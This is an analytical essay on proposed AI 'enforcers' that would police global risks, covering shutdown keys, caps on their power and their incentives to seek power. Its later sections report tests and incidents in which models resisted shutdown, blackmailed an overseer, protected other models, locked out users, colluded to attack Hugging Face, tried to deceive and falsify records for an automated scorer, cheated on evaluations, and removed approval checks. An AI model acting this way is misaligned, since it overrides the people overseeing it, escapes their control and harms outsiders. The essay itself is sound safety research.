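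The enforcer might also block its own retirement without breaking any rules. Neyman requires a consensus to retire it. If five major powers had to agree, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance of consensus would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If the enforcer used honest arguments to lower one power's chance to 20 percent, the chance of consensus would fall to about 8 percent. Even a strict ban on deception wouldn't prevent this, so the builders would also have to restrict what the enforcer may say about its own future.

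One reply is to take the judgement away from the enforcer. The builders could give digital keys to seven people in different countries and have the enforcer shut down whenever enough of them used their keys, whatever their reasons. Suppose violators have a 5 percent chance of obtaining any given key, and each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when the others want a lawful shutdown. If all these chances are independent, the number of keys required greatly affects both the risk that violators can shut the enforcer down and the risk that a lawful shutdown fails.

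| Keys required | Chance that violators can shut it down | Chance that a lawful shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | less than 1 in a billion | 52% |

Five keys seem a good compromise here, but the numbers would be worse if violators could threaten several keyholders at once. The enforcer could also block a shutdown itself, by winning over three keyholders if five keys are needed, or just one if all seven are. The keys spare the enforcer from having to judge its overseers' motives, but they don't replace a corrigible goal, because the enforcer must also have no wish to influence its overseers.

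Harms's proposal offers a more principled way to tell an order from an attack. A system whose only goal was to keep its principals in control would let them switch it off, because doing so exercises their control, but would resist a violator's attempt to switch it off, because the principals would then lose control. It would not need a separate duty to protect itself. The indifferent enforcer and Thornley's agents have no such reason to tell the two apart, so people would need to guard the switch for them.

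But keeping the principals in control could also require the enforcer to intervene widely. Violators could kidnap, bribe or deceive the principals, so it might guard their homes, read their messages and investigate everyone they met. A corrigible enforcer would stop if the principals told it to, but they would have to notice the problem first, and the people around them would have no say. Harms warns that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and that a superintelligent one should answer only to wise representatives, whom he has said he doesn't trust governments to choose. If the principals wanted to expand the enforcer's powers for their own purposes, its corrigibility would make that easier.

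Builders could reduce this danger by making the enforcer much easier to stop than to expand. One key might pause it for a week, five might retire it, and giving it a new power might take all seven. A violator who stole one key could then gain only a week, provided the key couldn't be reused soon afterwards. A week would matter little if building a rival superintelligence took months, but it would be enough time to release a virus. People would therefore need their own police and laboratories to handle threats of that kind for a week without the enforcer.

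## Whether a fixed footprint can hold against violators who adapt

Builders choose an enforcer's budget or impact penalty to suit the violators they have in mind. Twenty years later, violators will have better tools and will have studied how the enforcer works. Supporters of limits think overseers can settle on a sufficient level of enforcement. Critics doubt that any fixed level will stay sufficient, so they expect people either to lift the limit or to let the enforcer fail.

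The earlier model can represent this if it includes a, the capability of the violators. Each unit of a doubles the chance of a violation, just as each unit of the enforcer's resources r halves it:

p = 0.10 × 2^(a − r).

Suppose the builders cap r at 6, while a starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year. The risk in the first year is 0.16 percent. It doubles every year and reaches 10 percent six years later, as high as it would have been at the start with no enforcer at all. The chance of at least one violation over those seven years is about 19 percent, compared with 1 percent if the violators had never improved. (The formula breaks down after about nine years, when p would pass 100 percent.)

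The rate at which *a* rises is invented, and the timing of the risk depends heavily on it. The yearly risk passes 1 percent after 2.7 years if *a* rises by 1 per year, but only after about 27 years if it rises a tenth as fast. But Goertzel does expect *a* to keep rising. One premise of his case for a Nanny is that technology lets people do more and more damage with less money, education and intelligence, and he sees no reason for this trend to stop.

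### Growing the enforcer or holding others back

The risk depends only on the difference between a and r, so the enforcer can keep it down by raising r, holding a down, or both. The table shows the position after six years.

| Policy | Enforcer's resources (r) | Violators' capability (a) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the enforcer, leave others free | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| Let the enforcer grow, leave others free | 12 | 6 | 0.16% |
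| Cap the enforcer, hold others back | 6 | 0 | 0.16% |
| Some of each | 9 | 3 | 0.16% |

Capping the enforcer's own resources therefore redirects the instrumental pressure towards restricting everyone else, because the enforcer often can't tell in advance whose inventions a violator will use.

Builders could cause the same shift by penalizing the enforcer for its hardware. Let each unit of resources carry a penalty of c a year, as before, and let each unit by which the enforcer holds others back carry a penalty of k. Both kinds of unit reduce the risk equally, so the enforcer uses whichever has the smaller penalty. If a has reached 6, c is 0.001 and k is 0.002, it acquires 12.1 units and does not hold anyone back. Now suppose that worried builders triple c to 0.003, and that the enforcer can push a back to 0 but no lower. It then pushes a to 0, which erases six years of everyone else's progress,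 and keeps only 4.5 units for itself, almost two-thirds less hardware than before.

The builders could penalize suppression too, or forbid it with a side constraint. But if they block both routes, the risk doubles every year.

Neyman would have the enforcer improve itself as other countries' AI advances. In the model, r stays a fixed distance above a. People gain more freedom to build things every year, but the enforcer also grows. If each unit of r takes a doubling of computing power, the enforcer needs about a thousand times as much after ten years and a million times as much after twenty. Its share of the world's computing need not rise if everyone else's grows equally fast, but nobody would ever be allowed to catch up with it.

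Each self-improvement also risks changing the enforcer's goal. If the enforcer upgraded itself once a year, and each upgrade had a 0.1 percent chance of corrupting the goal without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in 200 years would be about 18 percent.

Goertzel's Nanny avoids most of that risk because he would inhibit it from rapidly changing its own intelligence. Goertzel accepts that it could not then make itself dramatically smarter, and regards this as a temporary drawback that would last 200 years. But a Nanny that can't get much smarter has to stop others from overtaking it, and its mandate to block threatening technologies lets it do so. When critics asked how it would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works only while people remain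 that far behind, so the Nanny would have to prevent them from catching up, whether through AI or by enhancing their own brains.

One reader of *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post about Goertzel's essay, asked how the Nanny could block threatening technologies and still hand over control to a better AI after 200 years. The better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and someone would first have to research it and build prototypes. Carl Shulman replied that the Nanny would probably block only unauthorized or unsupervised advances.

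That helps only if the Nanny can understand the research it supervises. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how long institutions run by AI could last, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out that an AI watching a much more capable one may not understand what the other intends or what its actions will lead to. A dominant institution might therefore have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, "possibly by prohibiting all superior forms of AI", which is the same choice between growing and suppressing others.

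Neyman's plan leaves people freer to invent things, but Goertzel's enforcer changes less and is probably easier to understand. Goertzel's plan doesn't keep the footprint fixed either, because the footprint includes control over others, which grows as the Nanny holds back more progress. If people could have gained one unit of capability a year, the Nanny would be holding them back by 200 units at the end of its 200-year term. The inhibition also covers only rapid changes to the Nanny's intelligence, so it could still add robots and cameras.

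### How quickly violators catch up

Recent AI systems give some evidence of how long a technical lead lasts. Developers control access to closed models, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore roughly measures how long only a few companies have a capability before violators can get it too.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates this lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model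 from November 2025, at roughly half the cost per run.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 in its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. For general capability, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show clearly whether the lag is shrinking, but all are well under a year.

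A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint test by CAISI and its British counterpart found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

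If builders gave an enforcer the best AI available and then stopped improving it, violators might have equally good AI within a year. The enforcer would still have its computers, cameras and legal powers, but it would no longer be cleverer than the violators. An enforcer that kept improving could stay ahead, as the leading companies do now.

We can't infer from these figures how fast *a* would rise under an enforcer. AISI warns against extending its results to capabilities other than hacking, and the lag was measured in a world where companies compete freely and publish powerful models, which an enforcer might not allow. AISI also notes that nobody can recall an open model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards. A single release can therefore raise *a* permanently. An enforcer that only had to control one developer before the release might then have to search every computer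 that could run the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics hardware matched the leading models within a year. This doesn't mean that people could build a superintelligence at home, because training a model takes far more computing than running one. But the difficulty of controlling a model after its release gives an enforcer a strong reason to intervene early, against developers who have not yet harmed anyone.

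### Raising the cap in steps

Supporters of limits can reply that overseers could start with a small cap and raise it when violators improve. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar approach for institutions meant to last. An institution might first invest enough to stay stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years. It would not have to commit all the resources or decide exactly what to preserve at the start.

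How well this works depends on how often the overseers review the cap. Suppose they want the yearly risk never to exceed 1 percent while a rises by 1 each year. If they review the cap every year, they have to let the enforcer hold 4.3 units more than a at each review. If they review it every five years, they have to allow 8.3 units more, because the allowance must last until the next review. Neyman's consensus rule could make a cap in the night watchman's mandate very slow to change, so the overseers would have to grant more power in advance.

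Overseers also need to know how capable violators have become. The enforcer would have the best information, but it would have a reason to exaggerate the threat because it would gain from a higher cap. Independent tests like AISI's would help if the testers could assess violators' capabilities without relying on the enforcer.

A higher cap may be hard to lower again. A reader of Althaus's post compared the AI Nanny to Britain's income tax, which Parliament introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure and has renewed every year since. Raising the cap in steps keeps the decision with people, which is an advantage over letting the enforcer decide. But if the cap keeps rising, the enforcer eventually becomes as large as it would have without one.

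### Better defences and tolerable failures

Defensive technology could reduce the risk without giving the enforcer anything. Let d stand for the strength of defences that people hold themselves, such as vaccines and secure software:

p = 0.10 × 2^(a − r − d).

If d rises as fast as a, the risk stays at 0.16 percent with r capped at 6. This is the best reply to the critics because it is the only one here that lets the enforcer stay small without holding anyone else back.

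Open models lag behind closed ones, which could help defenders. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable open ones. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an article from The Next Web, reports a dispute about whether open models themselves help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

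Some evidence supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Attackers can study the code to find the flaw, then exploit it against users who don't have the fix yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox could shorten the delay, but the result shows that a defence can temporarily help attackers, so a and d don't always move separately.

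Whether defences count also depends on how the builders word the mandate. Better vaccines help an enforcer that has to prevent pandemics, but they hardly help one that has to prevent anyone from making a dangerous virus, because making the virus is a violation even if it infects nobody. A ban on building a rival superintelligence has the same problem, because building one would violate the ban even if people found ways to protect themselves from it.

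Overseers could also accept that the enforcer will sometimes fail. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction need not treat every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops all the egregious ones and rarely interferes with normal life. They also expect an institution to learn from the mistakes it notices, making similar mistakes less likely. An enforcer that learned this way could become more effective without more hardware.

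But accepting more risk helps for only a limited time if violators keep improving. In the model, raising the acceptable yearly risk from 1 to 10 percent lets the overseers keep the cap unchanged for 3.3 more years. And for some violations on an enforcer's list, even one failure is unacceptable.

### Institutions that last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. One of their example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, so their argument covers enforcers.

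The institution would store its goals digitally, correct copying errors, and keep copies in many places. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so people could not bring it down by refusing to cooperate. It could also run far more of these systems than there were people or disloyal AIs to watch. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to keep it. They are less sure that its AI systems would keep their original goals, though they suggest resetting the systems often to a tested state and having several of them vote on decisions.

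By their figures, a very large footprint could become much cheaper. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that they think probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. Using that much to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times the size of the world economy. But they cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest rate, the annual cost after ten years would be about $290 per person, or $2.3 trillion in total.

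They doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a comparable power, and from settling parts of space beyond its reach, where they could grow into a threat. An institution that relied on a weaker but more stable kind of AI might also have to hold back everyone else's AI, which would make it very close to Goertzel's Nanny.

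This strongly supports the claim that a dominant enforcer could hold on to power, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a small one could do its job. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about institutions that last for millions of years on Earth, because that would be possible even if technological progress stopped completely. In the model, stopping progress means holding a constant by force. An institution could also survive while failing at its mandate. They point out that biological pandemics would not threaten an AI civilization, since it would not run on biological hardware, so an enforcer could fail to stop a pandemic that killed most people and still keep operating.

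They also mention that violators might eventually stop improving, because a civilization could reach technological maturity, the point at which it has invented every major technology. If a stopped rising at 50, an enforcer with 56 units could keep the yearly risk at 0.16 percent without growing further. At that rate, a violation would still be 79 percent likely over a thousand years. A permanent mandate would therefore need a larger margin, but the enforcer could stop growing once it had that margin. Nobody knows how high a would be at technological maturity, or how large an enforcer would have to become before it could stop.

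### What would settle the dispute

A fixed cap can hold if the gap between violators' abilities and the defences against them stops growing. If the gap keeps growing, the overseers eventually have to enlarge the enforcer, restrict other people or accept more violations. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the gap will keep growing, which people could try to measure.

Existing tests mostly measure attackers' ability. The simulated networks that AISI uses have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they can't show whether well-defended organisations are becoming easier to attack. A better test would keep the amount of policing fixed and give both attackers and defenders the best AI they could realistically obtain. Repeating it every six months would show whether the share of successful attacks was rising. If the share held steady or fell over several years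 while AI improved quickly, that would be good evidence that a fixed cap on policing could work against hacking. A rising share would support critics of the cap.

For pandemics, the equivalent question is whether people can detect a new virus and produce protection against it faster than violators can design and spread one. For a rival superintelligence, the most important factor is how little computing power a hidden group would need to build it. If that amount stays well above what anyone can buy unnoticed, inspecting large computing sites might remain enough indefinitely. If it falls until ordinary computers suffice, no fixed footprint will be enough to enforce the ban on rival superintelligence, even if the same enforcer can prevent pandemics with its existing powers.

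## What tests and incidents show about today's AI systems

Nobody has built an AI enforcer, so the evidence comes from language models doing other work, such as solving maths problems, handling email or looking for security flaws. In most of the tests, the model acts as an agent, meaning it runs commands and works through many steps by itself instead of only answering questions.

These agents differ from an enforcer in several ways. Developers train them to follow instructions and avoid harm as well as to finish tasks, whereas a pure enforcer would care only about its prohibitions. Their tasks end after hours or days. They are also far from dominant, and Carlsmith and Tarsney both think the case for seeking power is strongest for a dominant agent. A model could therefore behave well in these tests and still make a dangerous enforcer, or behave badly for reasons that an enforcer might not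 share.

The tests can show whether models take extra power when it helps with an assigned task, and whether a plain instruction stops them. Suppose an agent takes over a computer it was supposed to leave alone. It may have worked out that the computer would help with its task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. It may have been trying anything that might raise its score, with little idea of what the computer was for. Or its instructions may have conflicted, and it followed the one its users cared about less. An enforcer's builders could fix conflicting instructions by rewriting them, but better wording would not remove a reason to take power that came from the goal itself.

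### Staying switched on

The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

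Thorstad isn't surprised that the models resisted shutdown, since they had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task lowered that only to 67 percent. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

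A Google DeepMind team argues in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions explain this behaviour better than a wish to survive. The team built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. It applied a stricter standard than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it obeyed the shutdown message immediately.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
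|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent in the first row overstates Gemini's resistance to shutdown. When it didn't comply, it mostly tried to submit its answers early, save its results or find out what the shutdown script did. Even when warned in advance, it sometimes tried to disable the script. In every run where it didn't comply despite the warning, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 89 percent of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

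The clearer wording also worked in all 500 runs of o3 and all 500 runs of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. But the DeepMind team did not test it on Grok 4, which had resisted Palisade's instructions most often.

A perfect record over 1,000 runs is good evidence that the instruction works in this test, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, if 10,000 copies of an enforcer were ordered to stand down, about 30 would keep running. The DeepMind team expects that resistance might reappear in a modified test or a large enough number of runs.

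The last row of the table is less reassuring for an enforcer than for Gemini. Gemini had already handed in its answers, so staying on would have served no purpose, but an enforcer with a permanent mandate would never finish its work. Overseers who tried to shut it down would always be interrupting that work, as in the first row, so they would depend entirely on the enforcer giving their order priority. The instruction that succeeded resembles the top objective in Nayebi's ranking, but it is a sentence in a prompt and comes with no proof that the model will obey.

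Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, accepts that the models showed what he calls narrow instrumental convergence, since they had a specific task and shutdown would have stopped them from doing it. He distinguishes this from a possible general tendency toward self-preservation acquired in training, and he no longer counts the test as evidence for that tendency. A reader replied that the theory has always been about the narrow kind, because a capable model would reach the same conclusion across many tasks. The reader argued that the clear instructions worked because today's models give even higher priority to following instructions.

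Even an enforcer with a narrow mandate seems worth worrying about, because its one task would give it a reason to resist. Nanda's results are encouraging because they suggest that people can override this reason in current models without removing it.

### Pressure on an overseer

Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic let a Claude 4 model read a fictional company's emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

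Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's own tests of the model, includes a version of the test, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about four out of five runs. Anthropic notes that the model normally preferred ethical methods, such as polite appeals to management, and blackmailed people only when the testers had removed those alternatives. The figure therefore measures what the model did when it had to choose between blackmail and replacement, and is weak evidence of how often a model would look for such a choice.

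Unlike the maths test, this test clearly shows a model using control over a person as a means to an end. The model didn't misread an instruction, and the threat's only use was to stop the shutdown. Still, the testers had put the secret and the deadline into the same small set of emails, which may have made blackmail look like the expected next step in the story.

An enforcer might end up in the same position outside a test. If parliament had heard its objections and voted to retire it anyway, the enforcer would have no polite appeals left. An enforcer that read its overseers' correspondence would also know many more secrets than the model did.

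Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Either explanation would be a problem for Neyman's idea of having an American and a Chinese night watchman oversee each other, since each might be less likely to report a fault that would get the other switched off. In either case, though, the model would be protecting the other system as an end in itself, not because of instrumental pressure.

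### Stopping at enough

None of these tests measures whether a model stops gathering power once it has enough, which is the main question about an enforcer. Pihlakas and colleagues came closer by asking language models to keep a quantity near a target over long simulated tasks. The models sometimes succeeded for a while and then started pushing the quantity ever higher, as if the goal were to maximize it.

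This probably has a different cause from the unlimited expansion that Bostrom and Omohundro expect, although it looks similar. In these tasks the extra units made the result worse, so a maximizer would have stopped. The models seem to have increased things habitually, perhaps because so many tasks reward that, or because they were repeating their own recent actions. If so, an enforcer built on a language model could expand past a budget of five units even though its mandate gave it no reason to.

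A more direct test would give a model a prohibition to enforce in a simulated world, an acceptable level of risk, and a list of optional powers it could take without penalty. Testers could then see whether it stopped taking powers once the risk was low enough. They could repeat the test without a stated risk limit, and again with an explicit instruction to take no more power than it needed. If the model stopped only when given that instruction, its restraint would come from obedience rather than from the goal.

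### Models that police their users

The closest thing to enforcement in existing models is a behaviour that Anthropic described in the same system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison and by VentureBeat. Testers placed Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, let it run commands on a computer, and told it something like "take initiative". It frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and police with evidence of the wrongdoing. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done this too, but less readily.

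Nobody had given Opus 4 a mandate to police anyone. Developers train models to refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing, which is a constraint on the model's own conduct. Opus 4 also acted to stop other people, as if the constraint had become a goal. Nozick's distinction between constraints and goals may therefore be hard to preserve in training, and an AI that is only supposed to avoid wrongdoing itself could end up enforcing that rule on everyone else.

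The instruction to take initiative accounts for part of this. A person given that instruction who then discovered a fraud might also think their employer wanted them to act. Locking someone out increases the model's control over others, but the model did it in response to a particular wrong it had already found, and didn't build up powers in case of later ones. The test is therefore better evidence that a model will take forceful action on its own judgement than that it will expand its own power.

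Anthropic thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. An enforcer would face this problem on a much larger scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million organisations are running a forbidden project, and that the evidence looks damning for all 100 and for 1 percent of the innocent ones. If the enforcer locked out every organisation that looked guilty, it would lock out 10,099, and 99 percent of those would be innocent. Violators could also plant evidence against their rivals to get them locked out.

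Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions that invite this kind of boldness. An enforcer's builders could hardly follow that advice, because most of an enforcer's job is to act against wrongdoers without waiting for orders.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The evidence from 2026 is more worrying because some of it comes from real computers. Early in the year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether they could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected that within months agents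 would be able to make them substantially harder to stop.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to break into that way, though they did not intend this.

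METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the hosting company Hugging Face and gained access to private data there. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

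The agents had quickly found a way to produce the hidden data without using the specified flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the data they already had.

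They therefore broke into another company to get past an obstacle that did not exist. An enforcer could make a similar mistake. If it wrongly believed violators were hiding from it, it would have the same reason to gain power as if they were, and it might keep believing this even if it found none.

METR had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR's staff did not have time to check the results carefully.

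| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or login details are the best evidence here of AI systems seeking power as a means to other goals. Infrastructure and login details are useful for many tasks, and the agents shared them with agents working on different tasks. That same week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, although METR could not tell whether they used it.

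But METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to discover something interesting, unlike the efficient planners that Omohundro describes. They seem to have treated access to computers as generally worth having, even before they knew how they would use it. This is no better than a careful plan for the people whose computers they enter. It might be worse in an enforcer, because a careful planner would at least leave alone the systems it had no use for.

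The instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, so bad wording is a poor explanation for what they did. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate with one another in some cases, but METR did not investigate how much this explained their behaviour.

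The agents had some of the inhibitions that Carlsmith thinks could restrain a power-seeking AI. One refused to join what it recognised as malicious activity. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen login details. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, a second agent objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. None of the agents in the records tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

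Carlsmith worried that a powerful AI would look for actions that its inhibitions did not cover. These agents' inhibitions had obvious gaps, since the same agents would break into a company's servers but balk at a misleading email. If an enforcer's inhibitions were as patchy, its builders could not assume that good behavior in one situation meant it would respect a limit in another.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

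The agents were more willing to sacrifice their own runs than the shutdown tests might suggest. Some of their experiments were likely to crash the run of the agent that carried them out, or end its chance of completing its task. Agents with little time left often volunteered for these experiments, and others gave in to pressure from the group. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

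This fits instrumental convergence better than it fits a survival instinct. An agent that wants to stay on only as a means to its goal has no reason to stay on once its own task is hopeless and it can help in some other way. A single copy of an enforcer might likewise accept shutdown because thousands of others would carry on with the mandate. Overseers who tested one copy at a time could then get a misleadingly good result. They would need to test whether the whole system accepted being switched off.

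The agents also gained control over one another. One of them divided the work of deceiving the scorer into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The agents developed their own rules for pausing or vetoing an action. Nobody had asked them to organise this way, and nobody was overseeing them. Neyman's proposal to split enforcement among several systems, with one deciding and another checking, depends on each system keeping to its role. But in July, agents that OpenAI had tried to separate were working together within hours of finding each other.

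At least a fifth of them also showed a clear inclination to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale. They were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to take humans into account. Falsifying records to raise a score is dangerous, but it doesn't expand a system's power in the usual sense. An enforcer that learned to favor a clean record could get one by hiding violations, and it would expand its power only as far as it needed to control the reporting.

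The records in METR's investigation were so long that it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and some of the attackers were copies of the same model. METR did not catch its copies lying, but could not rule out that they had described the agents too favorably. METR's staff also had only six days at OpenAI, and the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

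One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do that. This explanation is largely consistent with the warning, because it describes instrumental pressure in agents whose final goal was trivial, and an enforcer would presumably try at least as hard.

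### Crossing the boundary in other tests

A second incident happened that summer while AISI was comparing two simulated networks. Seven models were told to attack the networks, in a total of 122 runs, but some agents instead acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Willison reports that most of these cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and describes one agent that tried to slip a harmful change into other people's software and used a second, fake reviewer to vouch for it.

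Unclear instructions explain more of this incident than of the one at Hugging Face. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed which systems were in and out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed. An agent might reasonably have concluded that it was allowed to look for tools online, but it is much harder to see why it would conclude that it was allowed to deceive strangers. According to IT Brief UK, AISI's own explanation is that the agent persistently pursued the objective it had been given.

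Cheating seems common in hacking tests. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is weaker evidence than an attack on an outsider, since a model may interpret finding a shortcut as part of the task. But it suggests that models trained to get results will often treat rules as obstacles to get around, as Omohundro predicted.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, still have this problem. OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. According to the security company Socket, in a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about 13 per 10,000).

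In one case, monitors flagged Astra for setting up an automatic job with every available action allowed and approval for each action turned off. This is a small but clear example of an agent expanding powers beyond what anyone had granted. Monitors also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login details, even though Astra received fewer flags overall.

In September 2026, AISI reported that, in a separate set of simulations, Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to Socket, the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

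These results don't necessarily conflict. Routine programming gives an agent few reasons to attack anyone, and AISI's simulations may have given it more. A more capable model may also find ways to attack that a weaker one would miss, so the increase could partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are limited because a model that detects that it is being evaluated may behave better than usual.

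An enforcer would have stronger tools than a programming assistant and would face determined opponents, so a low rate of misbehaviour in routine work offers little reassurance. Even at the rate of 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, an enforcer that carried out a million tasks a year would receive about 630 such flags.

As well as training its models, OpenAI is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Monitoring helps only if people can still stop an agent after a monitor flags it, and an enforcer's builders could not assume that people could.
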